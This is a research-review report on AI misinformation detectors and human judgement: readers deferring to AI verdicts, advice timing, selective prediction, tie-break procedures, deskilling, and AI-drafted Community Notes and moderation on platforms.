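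Contributors to Community Notes wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts users had asked Grok about were accurate. Other contributors rated these notes "Helpful" 61% of the time, compared with 50% for notes calling such posts misleading. X's rules kept all the confirming notes hidden. Nearly 90% of the posts that Grok judged true had no note of any kind, so other readers couldn't tell whether anyone had checked them.

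Professional fact-checkers have good reason to concentrate on suspicious claims, because each check takes time. A detector can label every post, and its "true" labels would usually be far more reliable than its warnings. In a feed of 10,000 posts with 200 false ones, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate passes 8,820 true posts and 20 false ones. Its "true" labels would be right 99.8% of the time, compared with 16% for its warnings. But the 20 false posts it missed would then be explicitly labelled "true".

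### Doubt about accurate news

Warnings can also make people doubt accurate news, most obviously when the detector raises a false alarm, as He and colleagues found with their chatbot's wrong verdicts. A warning that an article contains errors, without identifying them, may also make readers doubt the facts that the article got right, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. A detector that judges individual claims therefore has an advantage over one that flags whole articles, if it can show readers which claim is wrong.

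General messages about misinformation can cause doubt without mentioning any particular true story. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw social media posts containing a fact-check, tips for spotting false news or a news report about misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false political claims.

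In the United States and Poland, almost all of these messages lowered belief in both false and true claims. The team had rewritten each kind of message to avoid this, for example by having the fact-check emphasise the claim instead of the politician who made it, but the new versions did no better. None of the effects was significant in Hong Kong, and those in the United States had disappeared a week later. General trust in institutions such as the media and science hardly changed in any of the three places.

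Other evidence suggests that fact-checks cause less doubt than general warnings. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*, people rated factual news as less credible after seeing misinformation or a warning about it, but not after seeing fact-checks. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggests that the general scepticism found in such experiments could partly result from including too many false items.

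Even a little general doubt could matter in an ordinary feed, because true stories greatly outnumber false ones. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, labels on some headlines reduced doubt about the unlabelled ones, unless true headlines also had labels. It is unclear which effect would be stronger on a platform that labels posts and regularly warns users about misinformation.

### One verdict seen by every reader

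Readers of a post often see how earlier readers reacted to it. If those earlier readers all saw the same AI verdict, their agreement may be much weaker evidence than it seems. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a line of people who judge a story one after another. Each person has a private impression of the story and sees the AI's verdict and all earlier judgements.

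In the model, an ideal reader adds up the evidence from these sources. A source that is right with probability p contributes ln(p/(1 − p)), with a plus sign if it points to "true" and a minus sign if it points to "false". If the AI's accuracy is a and the accuracy of a private impression is q, one AI verdict is worth

k = ln(a/(1 − a)) / ln(q/(1 − q))

private impressions. With an AI accuracy of 85% and a reader accuracy of 65%, k is 1.73/0.62, or about 2.8.

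Suppose the AI calls a story true but the first reader's impression is that it is false. The total is 1.73 − 0.62 = 1.11, so the reader still answers "true". The second reader learns nothing from that answer, because the first would have given it whatever their impression was. The second reader follows the AI for the same reason as the first, and so does everyone after them. If the AI is wrong, nobody corrects it. Fifty comments agreeing with the AI would look like fifty independent checks but would add no evidence to its verdict.

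This happens whenever the AI is at least as accurate as a private impression. If the AI is less accurate, the first reader follows their own impression, and later readers can learn from that. If the first reader agrees with the AI, everyone else follows. Overturning the AI's verdict takes two readers in a row who disagree with it.

The final consensus depends on which of these two cases applies. The table shows the results for readers who are right 65% of the time on their own.

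| How readers treat the AI | Consensus right when AI is right | Consensus right when AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As at least as accurate as themselves | 100% | 0% |
| As less accurate than themselves | 84% | 55% |

If an AI that is 85% accurate judges 1,000 stories, readers who accept every verdict are right about 850 of them. Readers who treat the AI as less accurate than themselves correct about 82 of its 150 mistakes but also overturn about 135 of its correct verdicts, so they are right about roughly 797. Readers who overturn verdicts at these rates would do better to accept them all if the AI is right more than about 78% of the time. That threshold rises to about 91% if spreading a falsehood is three times as harmful as rejecting a truth.

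### How real readers weigh the verdict

Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people judging news stories. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people alone about 51.5%. Ideal readers would have given the AI's verdict about 18 times the weight of their own impression, and all of them would have followed it.

Real participants gave the AI's verdict about half as much weight as their own impression, and 3.5 times the weight they gave one earlier participant's judgement. But about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, enough to follow it at once, while 46% clearly trusted themselves more. The model could not clearly place the remaining third in either group.

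Most people's reluctance to follow the AI makes corrections possible, but it didn't protect these groups from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the consensus in groups that saw its verdict was right well under half the time. The model also suggests that reluctance lowers accuracy when people are close to guessing. A crowd with 51.5% accuracy would be right on about 60% of stories if it treated the AI's verdict as weaker evidence than its own impressions, and on 75% if it simply followed the AI.

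Trusting an inaccurate AI is worse than having none. In a simulation with readers who were right 70% of the time, the crowd was right about 77% of the time when readers treated an AI with 55% accuracy as weak evidence, but only 55% of the time when they believed it was more accurate than they were.

Lu and colleagues suggest giving different readers verdicts from different AIs, so that later readers see evidence from more than one source. They simulated a crowd in which 40% of readers trusted the AI too much and the rest too little. When the verdicts were 85% accurate, using different AIs raised the crowd's final accuracy from 85% to 99%. Sending a story to an expert when readers were slow to agree helped much less, because the readers who trusted the AI too much usually brought the crowd to agreement quickly.

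The simulated AIs made mistakes independently, but real detectors often make the same ones, as the language models in Pessianzadeh and colleagues' study did. Using several detectors would therefore help less in practice. The model also treats readers' private impressions as independent, although real readers share beliefs and prejudices.

### AI verdicts beside peers and experts

Real discussions can also include experts on the topic, who might catch the AI's mistakes. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, using 40 health headlines, half of them false. Participants saw the judgements of three, five or seven earlier participants, followed by one presented as an expert's. The researchers had invented the expert's judgement and made it wrong half of the time.

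Some participants saw an AI's verdict as well as earlier participants' judgements. Those earlier participants had also seen an AI's verdict. Across three experiments, 782 people judged headlines with an expert's opinion. The table shows how the AI's verdicts changed their discernment, in standard deviations, compared with seeing only the other people's judgements.

| AI accuracy | Expert's qualifications | All headlines | AI right | AI wrong |
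|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Claimed | +1.04 | +1.04 | – |
| 100% | Verified | +1.15 | +1.15 | – |
| 80% | Claimed | +0.37 | +0.73 | −0.76 |
| 55% | Claimed | No improvement | +0.86 | −1.09 |

Participants didn't know how accurate the AI was and couldn't tell its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. They followed the mistakes of both imperfect AIs, but the one with 80% accuracy helped because it was right more often. When it called real news false, people were less willing to share that news. Overall, neither imperfect AI improved people's choices about what to share.

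The AI influenced people more than the expert did, even when the expert's qualifications were verified. A perfect AI helped most when the expert disagreed with it and was therefore wrong. The same influence would be harmful if a real expert were trying to correct a mistaken AI. People may also trust real experts more than these invented ones, whose judgements were no better than chance.

Part of the AI's influence came through other readers. Its correct verdicts made earlier participants more accurate and its wrong ones made them less accurate, and these participants' judgements then influenced later participants. Participants gave their peers' judgements less weight when the peers agreed with the AI. They may have realised that such agreement was not independent evidence, but they didn't discount it completely.

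### Fewer mistakes, but harder to correct

A more accurate detector misses fewer falsehoods and raises fewer false alarms, but readers who know how accurate it is have more reason to believe its remaining mistakes. The table covers a feed of 10,000 posts, 200 of them false. It shows how strongly a reader would believe the posts that the detector gets wrong, if that reader is undecided about a post and knows the detector's recall and false-alarm rate.

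| Detector | False posts missed | Belief in each | True posts flagged | Belief in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 10% false alarms | 20 | 90% | 980 | 10% |
| 99% recall, 1% false alarms | 2 | 99% | 98 | 1% |

The better detector makes a tenth as many mistakes, which far outweighs the stronger effect of each mistake. Real readers also react much less than this ideal reader, as shown by the small changes in accuracy ratings in Pennycook and colleagues' study.

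More accurate detectors may do little to reduce general doubt. Hoes and colleagues found such doubt after ordinary fact-checks and advice, so warnings could cause some of it even if they were all correct.

When readers can see each other's judgements, a more accurate AI leads to fewer wrong consensuses but makes each one harder to correct. If the AI's accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, its wrong verdicts fall from 150 to 50 per 1,000 stories. But for readers who are right 65% of the time, each verdict carries as much weight as 4.8 private impressions, up from 2.8. A platform that improves its detector will still need a fast way to withdraw wrong verdicts, because it can rely less on its users to correct them.

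## When advice arrives, and what repeated use does to people's own skill

Readers can catch a detector's mistakes only if they form their own judgement, and when they see the verdict may affect whether they do. A platform can show the verdict before people read a post, after they judge it, or only when they ask. It can also withhold the verdict on posts where the detector is unreliable. These choices affect how often people follow the detector, and perhaps how well they later judge without it.

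### Before or after the reader's own judgement

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) tested the timing of advice with clips from the British television show *Golden Balls*. In the final round, two contestants each secretly choose to split a prize or steal it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always promise to split, yet 46% steal. Participants who watched the clips predicted 53.5% of the choices correctly, while a program trained on features such as the contestants' faces, voices, words and ages predicted 65.6% correctly.

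In a second experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. The program flagged four clips, two as very likely to end in stealing and two as very unlikely, and three of the flags were right. One group saw each flag before the clip. Another saw it after the clip, on the page where they entered their estimate. A third group saw no flags.

| Group | Estimated chance of stealing, "unlikely" clips | Estimated chance of stealing, "likely" clips | Correct, "unlikely" clips | Correct, "likely" clips |
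|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 37.4% | 43.7% | 62.7% | 40.7% |
| Flag before the clip | 26.7% | 64.7% | 66.6% | 60.9% |
| Flag after the clip | 36.3% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 46.9% |

Across the two kinds of clip, participants were right on average 52% of the time without flags, 55% with late flags and 64% with early ones. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every flag. Early flags closed about half of the gap between 52% and 75%, and late flags closed about an eighth.

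Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who see the flag first can watch the clip for signs that it is right, while people who have already formed a view compare the flag with that view and give the flag less weight. Participants' own accounts fit this explanation. The two groups thought the program about equally accurate, but those who saw the flags late mostly said they had relied on their own beliefs.

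The early flags helped because they were much more accurate than the participants. If a detector is less accurate than the people using it, early flags will probably do more harm than late ones, because people will look for signs that support a flag even when it is wrong.

Earlier research loosely fits the same pattern. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy list 13 studies of advice from algorithms. Advice affected decisions in all nine studies that gave it before people had formed a judgement, and had little effect in the four that gave it afterwards. But the studies also differ in subject and participants. Judges and restaurant inspectors, for example, received the advice late and may have ignored it because they were experienced.

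Evidence from deepfakes points the other way. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* describes a large online experiment in which AI advice improved detection, but it made no difference whether people saw it while deciding or after a first judgement. Advice may influence people less when they see it while deciding than when they see it before the video starts. Late advice can also help a good deal. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, people who saw the detector's estimate after judging a video became 7 points more accurate.

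The timing of a warning may hardly matter for a headline in a feed, because people read the headline and its label almost together. It probably matters more for videos and long articles, where a platform can put the warning at the start or the end. A fact-check published days later may never reach the first readers, and those it does reach will already have formed a view.

### Verdicts on request

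*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) examined who asks for a lie detector's verdict. In the experiment, 2,040 people each judged one short statement about a stranger's weekend plans. Half of the statements were lies. A classifier trained on such statements was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but mislabelled 47% of the true statements as lies. Participants earned £0.50 for a correct judgement, and some could buy the classifier's verdict for £0.05.

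| Group | Followed "true" verdicts | Followed "lie" verdicts | Accuracy of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | – | – | 46% |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 87% | 40% | 56% |
| Verdict for sale | 94%* | 85%* | 51% |

*Among the 31% who bought the verdict.

People who bought the verdict followed it 88% of the time, compared with 57% when everyone was shown it. The difference was largest for accusations. Suspicious people may be keener to ask for a verdict, which could explain the difference. Von Schenk and colleagues checked this with a fourth group, whose members could request the verdict but never received it. In that group, those who asked accused the writer 28% of the time and the others 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

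The buyers seem instead to have been people willing to trust a classifier. von Schenk and colleagues note that the results make sense if about 30% of the people who saw the verdict automatically behaved like buyers and the rest ignored it. In that case, the whole group should have accused the writer about 40% of the time after a "lie" verdict and 15% after a "true" one. The actual figures were 40% and 13%. Showing the verdict to everyone may therefore add few people who act on it. The group that saw it automatically was still about 6 points more accurate than the group that could buy it, but this gap could be due to chance.

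People were more likely to ask for the classifier's verdict if they thought it was better than they were, or better than the average person. Their opinion of its overall accuracy made no difference. This is a weakness of giving verdicts on request, because people often misjudge their own ability, and those who most need a verdict may not realise it. In the *Golden Balls* experiments, participants' estimates of how many choices they had predicted correctly were unrelated to the actual number.

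The fee may also have put off people who were only curious. When DeVerna and colleagues let participants click to see ChatGPT's answers, participants opened more than half of them, though their discernment didn't improve. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a free verdict might attract more users who feel less committed to following it.

If people who ask for verdicts do follow them more closely, accuracy matters more for a chatbot that answers readers' questions than for a label that most readers ignore.

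### Leaving uncertain items to people

A detector can also be set to withhold judgments on the items where it is least reliable, which researchers call selective prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied what people should be shown in such cases, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The system classified photographs by whether they contained an animal and passed about 1% of them to people. It was right on 98% of the photographs it kept, but would have been right on only 58% of those it passed on.

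The team showed 198 people 80 of the photographs that the system had passed on to people, chosen so that its guess was right for half of them. Each photograph appeared with no message, the line "AI model deferred", the system's guess, or both the line and the guess.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The system's guess | about 56%* |
| Both | about 59%* |

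*Calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

The guess lowered accuracy because wrong guesses did more harm than right ones did good. Compared with no message, a right guess raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. When the guess was right, about 70% of people would have agreed with it anyway, so it could improve the judgments of only the other 30%. When it was wrong, about 55% would have judged the photograph correctly alone, and the guess could mislead any of them. By these figures, showing the guess would raise accuracy only if it were right on more than 63% of the photographs that the system passed on.

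Telling people that the AI had deferred may have helped because they took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and looked more carefully. Bondi and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They also doubt that the same result would hold for other material or other users. A person paid to study photographs has more reason to concentrate than someone scrolling through a feed, and looking harder at a headline may not reveal whether it is true.

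Still, the experiment suggests that platforms should leave out a detector's guess when it is barely better than chance. The wording matters too, since some readers may have taken ChatGPT's "unsure" answers as support. A line such as "We could not check this" doesn't suggest that a claim is true or false.

### A second person for disagreements

Berger and colleagues go further and remove the advice altogether. Their procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, works as follows:

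1. A person judges the item without seeing the AI's verdict.
2. The AI judges the same item.
3. If the two agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the item, also without help from the AI, and that answer is final.

Because there are only two possible answers, the final decision is always the majority view of two people and one AI, so at least one person always agrees with it.

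Suppose both people have an unaided accuracy of h, the AI has an accuracy of a, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy = h·a + h(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h = h² + 2h(1 − h)·a

Each extra point of AI accuracy therefore adds 2h(1 − h) points, where h is the proportion of the time that people are right. For people who are right 65% of the time, the gain is 0.455 points. It is 0.249 points when the same people receive advice and follow it at the average rates across the ten datasets.

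| AI alone | People with advice | Tie-break procedure | Items needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.5% | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 70.7% | 76.4% | 42.5% |
| 85% | 73.2% | 80.9% | 39.5% |
| 95% | 75.7% | 85.5% | 36.5% |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, the tie-break procedure gains about 4.5 percentage points and advised people gain 2.5. But with these people, the procedure does better than the AI alone only when the AI is right less than about 78% of the time.

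Berger and colleagues used their ten existing datasets to compare the procedure with ordinary advice. They simulated the procedure by combining the AI's verdicts with the judgements of every possible pair of people who had worked without advice. It was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points when the team pooled the data. The gain was 4.6 points for deepfake videos and 3.0 points for news headlines. The interval for headlines ran from −4.2 to 9.9, so the headline data alone can't show that the procedure is better.

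The gain came from the items on which the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received advice switched to its verdict only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. If errors were independent, the second person would be right equally often in both cases. The second person was right less often when the AI was wrong, which suggests that items the AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people.

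Compared with people who received advice, the tie-break procedure was 10.4 points more accurate on items the AI got right and 11.9 points less accurate on items it got wrong. At those rates, the procedure is more accurate overall only if the AI is right on more than about 53% of items.

The tie-break procedure also depends on people being able to do the task. If both people are guessing, even a perfect AI can raise accuracy only to 75%. On the hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time, telling them the AI's verdict and its accuracy worked about 6 points better than the procedure. The procedure did better than advice with explanations or similar information in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all three on hotel reviews.

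The procedure's main drawback is the extra labour. The share of items that needed a second person ranged from 20% for experienced doctors examining the bowel to 49% for hotel reviews, and was 48% for headlines. Part of the procedure's advantage may come from using more people, since it was compared with one advised person per item. Real tie-breakers would also know that they see only disputed items, which could make them more careful, just as the message about deferral may have made people more careful with the wildlife photographs.

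An organisation can reduce the cost by choosing who breaks the ties. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into thirds by unaided accuracy. People in the lowest third did 17 points better in the procedure than with advice when someone from the top third broke the ties, but 1 point worse when the tie-breaker was from the lowest third. A newsroom could have junior staff judge every item and senior staff judge only the disputed ones.

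This arrangement doesn't suit a reader scrolling through a feed, who has no colleague to ask and wants an answer in seconds. A platform could use the procedure to decide which labels to show, but readers would receive the result as advice and could ignore it like any other label.

### A month of help from a chatbot

All of these experiments measure judgement while people have the AI's help. Regular users might learn from the AI's verdicts and become better at judging alone, or stop practising and become worse. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks as they judged news photographs with captions, some real and some AI-generated.

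In each session, participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot and judged them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, searched the web, and tried to change participants' minds when they were wrong. Finally, participants judged four new items alone.

Discussing the items with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Participants who had been wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, a much higher rate than Berger and colleagues found for ordinary advice. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, and almost all of the drop was on fake items.

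People gained 21 points with a chatbot that was always right. The team started with 55 items and removed the six that the chatbot misjudged. Seeing wrong verdicts might have cancelled some of the gain, and might also have taught participants to be more careful.

The 15.3-point fall is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems. It amounts to about 0.6 fewer correct answers out of four. Everyone used the chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show whether accuracy would have fallen anyway, for example because people were bored by the third session. The new items also came at the end of a roughly 40-minute session, when participants may have been tired.

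Differences between the items could also explain the result. The team divided the 49 remaining items among the three sessions, and the analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between items. Accuracy dropped on fakes and stayed the same on real items, as it would have if the fakes in the last session happened to be more convincing. A general drift towards answering "real" fits less well, because it should also have raised accuracy on real items.

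A lasting loss of skill should also appear at the start of a session, before people talk to the chatbot. There, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, with an interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. It had been slightly higher in week two. Rani and colleagues themselves suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the larger drop. The study gives no sign that a month of correct explanations made people better at spotting fakes, but it can't establish that the chatbot made them worse. (Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the team excluded 10 for failing attention checks, so the results may also not hold for less persistent users.)

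Participants' impressions of what they learned can't replace a test of their skill. About 27% of them went from doubting the chatbot to saying more confidently that it had taught them something, but the group as a whole didn't improve. The team also sorted participants loosely by their comments, quoting the same remarks from one person as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

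How the chatbot helps may matter. Participants later did somewhat better on new fakes when it had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29) and worse when it had asked how confident they were (−0.42). But Rani and colleagues tested 21 such chatbot behaviors against several measures, so some would appear to matter by chance. People who were already good at spotting fakes may also have had different kinds of conversations with the chatbot.

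Studies in other fields suggest that using AI may weaken people's own skills. Rani and colleagues cite one in which doctors who had used an AI tool became worse at detecting cancer without it. Berger and colleagues mention early evidence that students learn less when they rely on AI, and a study that found benefits when people first tried to solve a problem themselves. Judging first may therefore help people learn, even if it makes them less willing to accept the AI's verdict. But Rani and colleagues' participants always judged first and still didn't improve, so judging first isn't enough by itself.

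### Learning when to rely on a detector

Finding out the correct answer can help people get better at judging items alone, and it can help them learn when to trust the AI. The evidence is better for the second. In their first experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told some participants after each *Golden Balls* clip what the contestant had done. These participants became no better at predicting the choices. The useful clues may have been too weak or too numerous to learn from 20 clips.

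Learning whom to trust seems easier. Participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues learned to resist a wrong chatbot, but only when they saw the correct answers.

Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that feedback matters most when the AI also explains its verdicts. When people got both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One possible reason is that people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out which verdicts were right.

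This evidence is limited. Only 24 of the results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, while 148 came from conditions with explanations alone, and the two sets of studies differed in other ways. The typical study also gave people little time to learn, with a single session, no practice and about 30 items. Berger and colleagues could follow learning from item to item in only three studies. In those, people came to side with a more accurate AI only when they had useful signs of its quality.

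A platform could give news readers such feedback by telling those who saw a warning what fact-checkers later concluded, including when the warning was wrong. It could also occasionally ask readers to judge a post that fact-checkers have already rated, then show them the detector's verdict and the correct answer. To find out whether this teaches people anything, the platform would need to give the feedback to a randomly chosen group of readers and withhold it from another, then test both groups weeks later on new posts without the detector.

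## Detectors that work behind the scenes for platforms and fact-checkers

A detector can be useful even if readers never see its verdicts. A platform can use the verdicts to remove posts or show them to fewer people, to choose which posts staff check first, or to draft corrections for people to approve. These uses are the strongest reason to improve accuracy even if readers handle labels badly, because no reader has to weigh the verdict. Mistakes still do harm, but they may harm people other than the readers.

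| Use | Who makes the final decision | What a mistake does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or demoting posts | The platform, when it sets the threshold | Hides a true post or leaves a false one visible | Authors and readers |
| Drafting corrections | People who review the drafts | Wastes reviewers' time or puts a wrong correction under a post | Reviewers, and readers if the reviewers miss the mistake |
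| Choosing what staff check | Moderators or fact-checkers | Wastes staff time or leaves a false post unchecked | Staff and readers |

### Removing and demoting posts

A platform that automatically removes every flagged post accepts all of the detector's verdicts, so R and W in the advice-taking formula are both 100%. Each extra point of detector accuracy then adds a full point to the share of posts handled correctly, compared with about a quarter of a point with advised readers. Removal could still lose some of its benefit, because authors can repost a false claim in new words and people can come across it elsewhere.

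The detector's false alarms also take full effect, because readers can't overrule a verdict on a post they never see. When people see a mistaken label, they can overrule it, as they usually did in Berger and colleagues' data. Readers don't know what they have missed when a post is hidden, though the person who posted it may be able to appeal.

Platforms can instead demote a post, which means ranking it lower so that fewer people see it. Let p be the chance that a flagged post is false, H the harm avoided by hiding a false post, and B the benefit lost by hiding a true one. Removal does more good than harm when

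p > B / (B + H)

If a false post does as much harm as a true one does good, removing flagged posts is worthwhile only when more than half of them are false. If a false post does nine times as much harm, the share only has to exceed 10%. Demotion that halves a post's views halves both the harm avoided and the benefit lost, so it makes a poor detector less damaging but doesn't change the break-even point at which a detector becomes worth using.

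Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that, across all of its content rules, it had removed less than 1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram, and less than 0.1% by mistake. Social Media Today quotes a passage in which Meta put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nightingale, writing for *The Post Millennial*, put Meta's count at more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

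A platform can make fewer mistakes by removing less. Meta reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that total removals of some kinds of content fell by as much as 50% over roughly the same period. If removals and mistakes both halve, precision stays the same. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) adds that Meta didn't explain how it had calculated the reduction in mistakes.

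The number of mistakes can also rise while their rate stays steady. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its rate of mistakes had remained consistent in the last quarter of 2025, except that the number of mistaken removals had increased by over 100%. These figures include mistakes by human reviewers, and none of them shows how often Meta wrongly demotes a post or how accurate its systems are on misinformation alone.

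### Drafting Community Notes

On X, AI programs can now write Community Notes, but people still decide which notes appear. X displays a note under a post only if volunteer raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Ordinary readers therefore see a mistake in a draft only if the raters miss it.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested such a program on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One language model searched the web and X for evidence, and another judged whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The program skipped 29% of posts as unlikely to mislead people and 7% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

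Raters found the AI notes more helpful. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters gave human notes about 0.79 on average and AI notes about 0.10 more. The difference was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI notes' advantage also looks smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time and rated the AI note higher in 54% of the remaining cases.

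X nevertheless displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. AI writers can see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes often arrived later and received fewer ratings (typically 22, compared with 51 for human notes). X's scoring formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

Helpfulness ratings don't measure whether a note is accurate. Among raters who found fault with a note, 24% called the AI notes incorrect and 23% called the human ones incorrect. The AI notes did better on sources and neutral language, but 37% of these raters said an AI note wasn't needed, compared with 26% for human notes. Often the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Li and Bakker also didn't measure whether the notes changed what readers believed.

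AI notes look more successful in platform-wide data. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But people can write about any post, while AI writers choose from posts that users have flagged, so the difference in posts may explain part of the gap.

AI programs now write about half of the notes that readers see. Indicator (2026) found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The largest AI writer is X's own, which its developers describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026, it wrote 52% of visible notes while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings.

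X's program saves effort by predicting which posts will end up with a displayed note and filtering out the rest. In the largest feed of candidate posts, it kept 17% of 682,889 posts. Before filtering, the feed included 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a displayed note. Afterwards it included 55.8%, so the program removed about a quarter of the posts with displayed notes that had been in the feed. This loss is limited because people can still write notes on the posts the program skips.

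The filter learns what raters approve, and what they approve isn't always true. A more accurate program may write better notes, but readers benefit only if raters recognise that they are better. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI note, but some contributors may have stopped checking a post once it had one.

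### What professional fact-checkers need

Fact-checkers have more time and training than most readers, but a verdict without an explanation is of little use to them because they have to justify their conclusions in public. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents. Six used AI tools to find claims worth checking. These tools' mistakes mattered little because the fact-checkers still investigated each claim themselves. They were much more sceptical of tools that judge whether a claim is true.

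The fact-checkers wanted to see which sources a tool had used, why each was relevant and what steps it had taken, so that they and their readers could repeat the check. They preferred original sources, such as court documents and official data, whereas automated systems tend to rely on Wikipedia, news articles and existing fact-checks. Several fact-checkers didn't know how to interpret a confidence score. One said a score alone would make him more sceptical, and he would want the reason for the doubt, for example that a report's author had often had papers retracted.

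Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the tools have changed since the interviews took place in mid-2024. Some newer detectors do show staff when to be careful. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes one in which a language model scores a text on features such as emotional language and faulty logic. A separate "caution index" rises when repeated scores differ, when the text may be ironic or when two estimates of the risk disagree. A fact-checker can then see that the result is doubtful, but doesn't get the sources that Warren and colleagues' participants wanted.

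### Flagging too much or too little

Two detectors with similar overall scores can help staff to different degrees, because some mistakes take longer to correct than others. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) tested this with 78 professional annotators, who had to mark every face in 30-second videos so that software could blur it. One group worked without AI, one checked marks from an AI tuned to flag too little, and one checked marks from an AI tuned to flag too much.

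| AI help | F1 of the AI alone | F1 of the annotators | Hours per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.945 | 1.05 |
| Flags too little | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.91 |
| Flags too much | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.73 |

The AI that flagged too much scored lower on its own, but annotators who used it worked 20% faster and missed fewer faces than those who used the other AI. Deleting a wrong mark took two clicks, but adding a missing face could mean adjusting its outline across many frames.

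The annotators then marked 12 more videos without AI. Those who had spent two to three weeks with the AI that flagged too little were slower than the other groups, and they missed more faces than those who had used the AI that flagged too much. Xu and colleagues suggest that these annotators had come to accept the AI's incomplete marking as good enough. The two AIs also used different software to follow faces from frame to frame, so the amount of flagging may not explain all these differences.

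For fact-checkers, too, a detector that flags too much helps only if they can dismiss false alarms quickly. Someone choosing claims to investigate can skip an unsuitable one at a glance, but disproving a wrong verdict may take hours. Even quick checks take a lot of time when false posts are rare. In the earlier example of a feed with 200 false posts among 10,000, lowering the detector's threshold to raise recall from 90% to 99% would increase the number of flagged posts from 1,160 to 4,180. Staff would have to check 3,020 more posts to find 18 more false ones. At one minute per post, each extra false post would take almost three hours to find.

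### Sending uncertain items to people

Platforms can reduce this work through selective prediction, also called triage, in which people judge only the items the detector is uncertain about. According to EMARKETER, Meta similarly uses language models to clear its review queues of posts that very probably break no rules.

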